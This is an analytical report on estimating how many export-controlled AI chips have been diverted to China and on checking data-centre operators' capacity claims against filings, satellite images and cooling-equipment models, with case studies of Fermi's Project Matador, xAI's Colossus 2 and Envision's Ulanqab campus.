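Researchers estimating diversion start from court cases and press investigations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both allegations that chips left the legal supply chain and reports on the market in which Chinese dealers resell them. Every chip that reaches a user in China illegally should leave the legal supply chain and then pass through this resale market, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to roughly the same total.

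The allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing capacity.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All others | 27,000 | 30,000 |

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of servers worth about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, although prosecutors allege that most of the servers went there.

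Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the difference of 50,000, but the GPUs Nvidia did not find could be in storage, in transit or at another site, so the model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 having reached China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export-control law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

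The true number could be lower than the total of 282,000 H100e, because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Leaving out Megaspeed and counting only the Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China gives about 60,000. The total also includes only cases that have become public, so the true number could be higher. Cases the authorities already know about can take a long time to become public. American authorities had put a hold on shipments to the company that bought the Supermicro servers long before the indictment appeared.

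To get from the allegations to a total, Epoch AI reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then divides by the share of all diversion that it thinks has come to light:

diverted compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ detection rate

The institute runs this calculation as a simulation, but it can be roughly reproduced with midpoints. The institute assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, which gives a midpoint of 106,000 H100e. The midpoint for Megaspeed is about 55,000, and the other cases bring the total to 191,000. Multiplying by 80% to account for inaccurate reporting gives 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. The simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

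Nearly all of that range comes from the detection rate. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million with a rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI based its assumed rates partly on those for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades, because catching one repeat offender can reveal many earlier deals. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two different upper limits for the detection rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

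### The resale market

Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of chips under American export controls, so dealers advertise them and reporters can interview the dealers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The *Financial Times* later reported sales of over $1 billion between April and July 2025, when the US government was also restricting the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

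The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through a dealer:

diverted chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share sold through dealers

For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer, with dealers handling about 82% of all diverted chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer, which gives 118,000 chips sold through dealers and 144,000 in total. For 2025, the model uses a wider range for the number of dealers because there was less reporting. For the months of the H20 restrictions, it includes the possibility that individual dealers sold at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year.

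Sales per dealer are uncertain, and the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom. The bottom matches an average from press reports, while the top assumes that a dealer can sell a thousand chips every month. The resale evidence gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion evidence because indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of about 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the resale figure because both distributions include a few very large values that raise the average.

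Averaging the two estimates also gives a narrower interval than either has alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Some are not, because several of the same cases appear in both lists and both estimates rely on journalists to find dealers and deals. The institute also cannot tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale came from the alleged Supermicro diversion. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

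### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 that year. They raised their estimate after journalists reported much larger deals.

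They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Information on stock was available only on one of the three, and only for some sellers. It averaged about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying these averages to all the listings gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs

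This is close to the estimate for the year, but it measures the stock that sellers claimed to have at one moment. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and that the largest deals probably never appear online. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the listings can support little more than that.

Their model gave a 95% chance that many small dealers were bringing in chips, but only a 20% chance that small and mid-sized cloud companies were also diverting chips, from larger orders. By the end of 2025, two large alleged cases dominated the evidence. If the allegations are broadly true, the 20% estimate was too low, at least for the later year.

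Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used the 2024 result to make an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compares these earlier figures with its own:

| Median estimate | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 1.2 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 1.3 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 | 1.5 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 | 1.5 |

The gap is wider in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix, with fewer of the old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025. The *Financial Times* found Blackwells widely available in China that year, and the Supermicro indictment of March 2026 alleges that their diversion began in April 2025. The similar chip counts are weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's result and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same source, including the number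 of dealers in 2024 and the range of sales per dealer.

### Incentives to look and to report

Exporters are well placed to know where chips go, but American law gives them little reason to find out. Grunewald and Fist point out that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, so a company that has done the minimum checks may be safer not knowing more. In the short run, Nvidia earns the same from a GPU wherever it ends up. Nvidia has argued that illicit trade would burden its business, plausibly so, since widespread diversion could lead the US government to restrict sales to more countries.

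In October 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia said the chip diversion that authorities and the media had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged diversion amounts to about a quarter of the AI compute that China has imported legally or made itself. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description, though Nvidia could still be right if most of the allegations prove false.

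Intermediaries and dealers who moved chips illegally want to hide past deals, but a dealer looking for customers may exaggerate their stock or advertise chips that do not exist. A count of advertisements can therefore be too high and still miss the largest sales.

The number of prosecutions depends heavily on how much the government spends on investigating smuggling. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases alone. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law limits its investigations inside China. Few prosecutions could therefore reflect a shortage of investigators rather than little smuggling. Officials who want a larger budget have a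 reason to emphasize the scale of smuggling, and Grunewald and Fist also recommend increasing the budget.

In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). If it becomes law, the number of known cases could rise even while diversion falls. An estimate that kept the detection rate at 25% would then wrongly show an increase in diversion.

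### Location reports from the chips

Software could also track where chips are. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software can show which country a chip is in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. Since the software is a tool for customers, it does not show the public or the American government where Nvidia's chips are.

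The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way of knowing where advanced chips are. It would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it connects to a network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that the signal would be the cheapest option. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing.

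Reports on the bill differ about what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional committee's release, describes mandatory location verification and a duty on chip makers to report credible information about diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that the version a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 does not force companies to build tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and that it lets some existing security practices count as compliance. The two accounts are compatible if the law requires companies to verify locations but leaves the method open. The quality of the data would then depend on the method, because a sworn statement, for example, relies on the company to report accurately.

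The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Under the House committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to finish the reporting rules, so it might receive no reports before late 2027. Outsiders would learn the totals only if the department chose to publish them.

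### Chinese users of chips abroad

Knowing where every chip is would not show who uses it. A Chinese company can rent computing capacity in another country and use it over the internet. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because the chips never enter China. It notes that American rules generally allow these rentals, subject to limits on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists.

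Suppose that a cloud company based in Singapore buys 100,000 GB200 GPUs, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Customs records and a location signal would correctly place the GPUs in Malaysia, while Nvidia's accounts would assign the sale to Singapore or to the server maker's home country. China would not appear in any of these records, even though the developer would have the use of about 250,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the alleged diversions combined. The developer could also rent the GPUs for only a few months, after which a customer in another country might use them.

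Nvidia's revenue figures give limited evidence of Chinese activity abroad. In the year to January 2025, companies with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion more of its revenue than customers with billing addresses there. Some of that money may have paid for equipment in other countries, but Chinese companies may also have used foreign billing addresses for goods that went to China legally. The figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and excludes GPU rentals from cloud companies, because the renters are not Nvidia's customers.

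Measuring rentals would require the cloud companies' customer records. Rental data would help in interpreting diversion, since a company that can rent chips legally has less reason to buy diverted ones, so tighter rules on renting could increase smuggling. Such rules may be coming, as the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lawmakers have cleared that bill for the same defence package.

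## What operators announce and file

The companies that run data centres know how many chips are working at each site and who is renting them. They publish some of this, in sources ranging from audited accounts to social media posts. The table ranks these statements by how serious the consequences would be for the company if they were wrong.

| Statement | Who checks it | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
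| Capital spending and lease commitments in annual accounts | Auditors and regulators | Restated accounts, fines, lawsuits, possibly prosecution |
| Contract backlog (revenue that customers have agreed to pay but the company has not yet earned) | Auditors can check that a contract exists, but not that the customer will stay | Often small, if the company warned that customers might cancel |
| Remarks on earnings calls | Analysts, who can ask questions | A falling share price, lawsuits from investors |
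| Press releases and websites | Journalists, sometimes | Bad publicity; lawsuits if investors relied on them |
| Executives' posts | Anyone who looks into them | Mostly reputation |

This ranking applies to statements about the past. American law protects many corporate forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and adds suitable warnings, so an opening date in an annual report may be no more reliable than one in a press release. Auditors check only the financial statements, not the business description.

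### Capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. To turn it into capacity, analysts divide it by a typical cost:

IT power = capital spending ÷ cost per gigawatt of IT power

Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt consists of $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

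SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, an analysis of SpaceX's IPO filing. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for 203 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of the company's largest site, shows its IT power rising from 239 MW in mid-January to 490 MW in early April, an increase of 251 MW. The two figures are fairly close, but by mid-June the site had gained another 456 MW, which would have cost about $17 billion. SpaceX could have paid for that equipment in 2025, in the second quarter of 2026, or over several years through loans and leases. A single quarter's spending is therefore a poor guide to the capacity that starts up in that quarter.

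The opposite timing problem occurs when a company buys chips before it can use them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that he may have chips in inventory that he cannot plug in. This admission is awkward for a chief executive, so it deserves more trust than a boast made in the same setting.

Leases will probably matter more as companies run short of cash. Epoch AI's research index, *AI data centers*, includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, use savings or lease more. When a company leases a finished building, the construction cost appears in the landlord's accounts, and the tenant reports a commitment to pay rent. Counting only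 the tenant's capital spending misses the building, and adding the rent to the landlord's spending counts the building twice.

Construction costs differ widely between sites. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. This must exclude the chips, since it is less than a quarter of the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI allows for construction alone. If SpaceX did build at that cost and paid the usual price for servers, the total would be $28.7 billion per gigawatt, and the first quarter's spending would pay for 269 MW instead of 203 MW.

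Morningstar's claim that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month also depends on leaving out chips. The two clusters have 430 MW of server power, so without chips they would have cost about $1.2 billion to build, slightly less than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing. Servers and networks at Epoch AI's usual cost would add nearly $13 billion, so SpaceX would need about 11 months to recover the full cost, not counting running costs.

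Power is also an imperfect measure of how much computing capacity the money buys. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100e and $12.9 billion, or about $47,000 per H100e. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, cost about $32,000 per H100e. The two sites cost almost the same per gigawatt, but Colossus 2 provides about 45% more computing capacity per dollar.

Finally, capital spending includes things other than AI data centres. AI accounted for 76% of SpaceX's first-quarter capital spending of about $10.2 billion, so treating the total as AI spending would overestimate the new capacity by about a third. Amazon's total also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. The error can be much larger for a young company that has bought land and power equipment but no computers. Fermi Inc.'s *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) reports about $1.67 billion of property,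 plant and equipment at the end of September. The formula would convert this to 44 MW of working data centre capacity, but Fermi had none.

### Project Matador

Fermi, which trades as Fermi America, is developing Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo, Texas. It raised $746 million in a stock-market listing in October 2025, after telling investors to expect the first million square feet of buildings by April 2026 and 1 GW of power by the end of 2026. It first planned 11 GW in total and later raised this to 17 GW.

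Fermi's website said the "initial phase" of construction was complete. Thomas (2026), in *The World's Largest Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*, checked this claim against satellite images for Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects. The images show that workers began clearing land in October 2025 and that the site looked essentially the same in April 2026 as in February. Fermi had not started on any of the data-centre buildings.

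Fermi Inc.'s *Form 10-K* (2026), which the company had filed at the end of March, explains the claim. It numbers the project's phases from zero. Phase 0 was site preparation, and Fermi lists 261 acres of cleared land, 11.3 miles of fencing, 7.2 miles of water lines and about 9,200 square feet of pads. The pads cover less than 1% of the building area Fermi had promised for April. The first buildings belong to Phase 1. Fermi's claim was therefore roughly true by its own definition, but few visitors to the website would have guessed that the completed phase contained no data centre.

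Thomas also compared Fermi's progress with other large sites. Six months after breaking ground at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had finished the shell of one building and was putting the roof on a second. Crusoe brought the first 200 MW into operation 13 months after work on the buildings began. If Fermi had signed a tenant in April 2026 and built at the same speed, its first buildings would have opened in May 2027, a year late.

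Cleanview sells access to its tracking data and has since used the case to advertise it, but Fermi's own disclosures support the main finding. Converge Digest's *Fermi America resets timeline for Project Matador* notes that in its annual report the company dropped its target of 1.1 GW by the end of 2026 because it had no tenant and needed financing. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) adds that Fermi's finance chief told analysts in March that further construction would wait for a tenant and financing. Investors who read the filing and listened to the call could have learned of the delay before Cleanview published its images. In May, according to Morningstar's *Fermi reports "uptick" in interest at Project Matador energy campus*, Fermi again said that construction was on schedule, by which it presumably meant the new schedule.

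The contracts have been as unreliable as the construction dates. In November 2025 Fermi announced that an unnamed tenant would advance up to $150 million for construction. Converge Digest, citing a company filing, reports that the tenant withdrew in December without paying any of it. Fermi's shares fell 34%, and investors sued.

In August 2026 Fermi announced a 15-year lease with TensorWave, a company that rents out AMD chips. Asianet Newsable's *Fermi Finally Has Its First Customer With A Potential AI Leader Guarantor* puts the lease at 222 MW and $6.5 billion in expected "contracted revenue". The two companies had ended the lease by 12 November. An analyst who had counted the 222 MW as future capacity would have had to remove all of it within three months.

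Even a firm contract can be hard to convert into megawatts. The TensorWave lease would have brought in only about $2 million per megawatt each year, apparently because TensorWave was to supply the chips. CoreWeave, which supplies the chips itself, earned roughly $8 million per megawatt in 2025, based on the average of its power at the start and end of the year. A billion dollars of backlog could therefore represent four times as much power at one company as at another.

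On the day it reported the end of the TensorWave lease, Fermi announced agreements with another unnamed customer for 600 MW from 2027. The agreements include a $200 million prepayment, but there is no lease yet. A customer that has paid in advance has more to lose by leaving than one that has only signed a letter of intent. But the earlier tenant never paid its advance, so it would be sensible to wait until the money appears in Fermi's accounts before relying on the deal.

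Satellite images of the site don't show everything Fermi has bought. In July, at the port of Houston, it took delivery of three gas turbines with a combined output of up to 780 MW. These could speed up the project later, but the site has nothing for them to power yet.

### Musk's claims about Colossus 2

Elon Musk has made many precise claims about Colossus 2, his company's site in Memphis, Tennessee. In late September 2026 he said that it was running 110,000 GB200 GPUs and 440,000 of the updated version, the GB300, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). Other evidence supports the first number better than the second.

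*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025 and estimated that their cooling capacity of about 200 MW could support roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI dates the start of the first cluster to about October. SpaceX later gave the same number of chips in its listing documents, along with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power.

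The match is slightly less exact than it looks. At the 2,093 W of IT power per GB200 used earlier, 200 MW would support about 96,000 GPUs, 13% fewer than 110,000. That difference is small for an estimate based on cooling equipment, and the count was published months before SpaceX's filing, so the first 110,000 chips are well supported.

The table lists what SpaceX told investors, as a test of the total of 550,000. The last column is server power multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual factor.

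| Stage in SpaceX's filing | GPUs | Server power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 251 MW |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | 456 MW |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW is the total in this table, so it relies on the company's own numbers. The institute independently checked that the expansion had taken place by June 2026. The cooling equipment it could see was enough for about 850 MW of IT power, and the power equipment for about 900 MW. Both estimates agree well with the filing's total, falling 5–10% below it.

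Musk's figure of 550,000 chips is 110,000 more than the filing's total. At the second cluster's power use per chip, the extra chips would need another 251 MW and bring the site to about 1,200 MW, roughly 40% more than the visible cooling could support in June. SpaceX had three months to close the gap and had added 456 MW in the ten weeks before mid-June, so Musk may have been right. But Epoch AI did not expect the next large increase until February 2027, when it projects 1,531 MW. *Tom's Hardware* saw new halls at the site in recent photographs, but no proof that they contained racks of GPUs.

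Musk may instead have counted chips that were on site but not all running, or not all at full power. Double counting could also produce his number. The filing's total of 440,000 GPUs already includes the 110,000 GB200s, so anyone who mistook the total for GB300s alone and added the GB200s again would get exactly 550,000. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

In the same statement Musk promised three more batches of 220,000 GB300s, one within days, one by the end of November and one by the end of December. These would bring the site to 1.21 million GPUs, which would need about 2.7 GW of IT power, nearly twice Epoch AI's projection for February 2027. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) reports that in early November Epoch AI still put the site at about 1.11 million H100e, the equivalent of 440,000 GPUs. Musk's claims therefore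 lacked outside confirmation, though they could still be correct, because Epoch AI may not yet have examined newer images.

Musk's record suggests that his numbers are more reliable than his dates. In 2025 he wrote that the first batch of 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2 would start going online in a few weeks, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. Some did start that autumn, but by his own account the full number wasn't online until September 2026. In January 2026 he said the site was operating at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 MW of cooling at the time. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power that month, and the site came close to 1 GW only in June.

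Musk had said that Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, and Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent the site provides a check on that figure. The announcement listed over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW, which Epoch AI considers roughly consistent with its own estimates. This is better evidence than another post by Musk, because a tenant has good reason to find out how many chips it is getting.

### Envision's campus in Ulanqab

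In August 2026 the Chinese energy company Envision announced the commissioning of an AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The w.media article *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says that the facility will support one million AI chips and deliver one million PFLOPS "when fully built". Its headline suggests that 2 GW is in operation, but the article gives no figure for the chips, computing power or electrical load installed so far.

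The design figures fit together reasonably well. Two gigawatts for a million chips is 2,000 W each, close to the 2,093 W for a GB200. If 2 GW is total facility power, a PUE of 1.4 would leave 1,429 W of IT power per chip, close to SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's 910C. This shows only that the plan is consistent, not that anyone has carried it out. The amount of computing planned is also unclear, because the number format is missing. One million PFLOPS is about 505,000 H100e if Envision meant dense 8-bit operations, but about twice that if it meant 16-bit.

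The installed capacity was probably far below the design figure. A million chips would be two-thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. A working 2 GW campus would have about twice the power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI still described in November as the world's largest AI data centre.

The building may also be too small for 2 GW. Envision gives its area as 120,000 square metres, or 1.3 million square feet. Ontiveros and colleagues thought that two million square feet could hold somewhat more than 1 GW at very high density. At that density, Envision's building would hold about 650 MW. It could hold more if the published area covers only the ground floor of a taller building. Alternatively, 2 GW could be the capacity of the campus's wind and solar plants, which usually produce well below their maximum. A database should therefore list 2 GW as planned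 capacity and leave installed capacity blank until there is a chip count, a power reading or a detailed image.

### Incentives to exaggerate or stay silent

Fermi shows how much a company and its founders can gain from a promising announcement. When it went public, co-founder and chief executive Toby Neugebauer's stake was worth about $6 billion, and the stake of co-founder Rick Perry, a former US energy secretary, was worth about $540 million. There was still no lease in November 2026, but the company's shares rose 26% in one day that month after the *Financial Times* identified its unnamed customer as Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*.

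Suppliers and governments are another audience for these announcements. Turbine makers have more orders than they can fill quickly, so a project that looks important may get its equipment sooner. Neugebauer told investors that two members of the US cabinet had helped Fermi obtain turbines from Siemens, and Fermi tentatively named its campus after President Trump. In China, w.media describes special AI zones, in Inner Mongolia and elsewhere, with tax benefits and access to renewable energy, which give developers a reason to present their projects as large and advanced. A large cluster can also attract researchers who want to train large models, and Musk's posts reach them as well as the other audiences.

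Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that someone announces a new "world's largest" off-grid data centre almost every week. A total based on such announcements would be much too high because it would include projects without tenants, financing or buildings.

Other companies prefer to say nothing. Amazon confirmed a planned 7.65 GW gas power plant for a data-centre campus in West Texas only after Cleanview exposed it and newspapers picked up the story. A company that is still buying land may fear that sellers will raise their prices, and one that needs permits may fear local opposition. SpaceX had to address the second risk in its listing documents, which warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The same documents omitted a cost of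 $2.7 million per megawatt that had appeared in the draft. The figure was flattering, but customers could have used it to bargain for lower prices.

Confidentiality can make a formal statement less accurate than a casual one. In 2025 Neugebauer, Fermi's chief executive, told *Business Insider* that the company's first prospective tenant was Amazon. Fermi then issued a statement categorically denying the magazine's claim. A year later, people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Amazon had taken part in the talks that collapsed in December. If they are right, Neugebauer's remark was true and the company's denial was misleading.

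Secrecy often extends to local government. In the United States, developers may ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before telling them who will use a data centre and how much power and water it will need. The officials can then discuss zoning and tax breaks while residents know only the name of the project or of an unfamiliar subsidiary. Officials usually still have to publish permits and answer requests for public records, though a company can ask them to withhold details as trade secrets. The user and the planned size can stay secret for months or longer, although the building is visible once construction starts. Databases that depend on announcements therefore tend to miss these projects early on, while including others that will never be built.

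Suppliers sometimes disclose what the operator does not. Before SpaceX filed its listing documents, xAI was a private company and did not have to publish accounts. But it rented gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, whose shares trade in New York. Ontiveros and colleagues used Solaris's investor disclosures to work out that xAI accounted for about 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book. The orders showed in 2025 that xAI was preparing for more than a gigawatt, though not when it would have the chips to use it.

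## Satellite, aerial and thermal images

Satellite images showed that Fermi had built no data centre on its campus. Such images are good evidence of construction because they do not depend on what the owner chooses to disclose. They are weaker evidence of computing capacity because they do not show the chips inside a building. To estimate capacity, analysts measure the cooling equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove, convert that to electrical power, and then work out or assume which chips use the power.

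### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually hears of a data centre from its owner, the press or another database before searching for it in satellite images. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, Epoch's analysts searched the county on Google Earth until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

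From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large, pale, flat roof, but it has different equipment on and around it. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and sit beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators are smaller boxes without fans, lined up in rows along the walls. A substation is nearly always nearby. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with transformers and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building and can be recognised only by the cables. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

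Cooling also helps distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs uses over 100 kW, while racks in other data centres commonly use about 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI leaves one of the three zones at Huawei's Horinger campus out of its AI estimate because that zone lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can find a data centre at an unknown location, because the buildings are too generic. The Mississippi search is consistent with this because the analysts already knew the owner and the county and had a similar building to compare. Scanning a whole country would produce many more false matches, for instance where a building stands near a substation that serves a factory next door.

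### What different images show

The resolution of an image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The table compares the main kinds of image, using as an example a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide, the size of those at a Google site in Nebraska.

| Image | Price | Width of the fan | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | Free | Half a pixel | Land clearing, new buildings, roofs |
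| Commercial, 50 cm | Paid | 11 pixels | Generators, substations, cooling towers |
| Commercial, 30 cm | Paid | 18 pixels | Number of fans on each cooling unit |

Sentinel-2 is a European satellite mission that photographs the same places every few days, so its images are good for dating construction. Google Earth offers sharper images for free, but users cannot choose the date. Images taken during construction can show what the roof later hides, such as foundations that suggest how many rows of racks the building will hold.

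Free images were enough to test claims by Khazna, an Emirati company building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. This was true, since a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April, and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an "initial project phase".

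Aerial images are sharper than satellite images, and whoever pays for the flight can choose when they are taken. Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 at the time. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

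It is harder to tell whether a finished building is operating. Parked cars in ordinary images prove only that people are there. The cooling equipment gives better evidence. In cold weather, water vapour may condense into a visible plume above a cooling tower, though the lack of a plume in summer means little. Spinning fans leave coloured fringes in images from many satellites, because these record each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between.

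Thermal cameras record heat, so they should show operation more directly. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. This is sharp enough to distinguish a warm roof or a row of chillers from its surroundings, but a 5.5-metre fan would be less than two pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal images from space as a subject for future research. Epoch AI already uses video and thermal images from drones at some sites to tell when the sites start operating and to identify their equipment.

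A thermal image can help show that a site is running, but it would be a poor measure of how many megawatts the site uses. Surface temperatures depend on sun and wind as well as on the computers, and a cooling tower loses most of its heat by evaporating water, without becoming very hot.

### The cooling model

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number, type and power use of chips are all difficult to determine from satellite images. Epoch AI tries to estimate power use with a cooling model. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw.

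Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Analysts can measure all of these in a good image. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling capacity should be somewhat higher than IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, but lower than total facility power. The overhead, meaning the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, should therefore be between 1 and the site's peak PUE.

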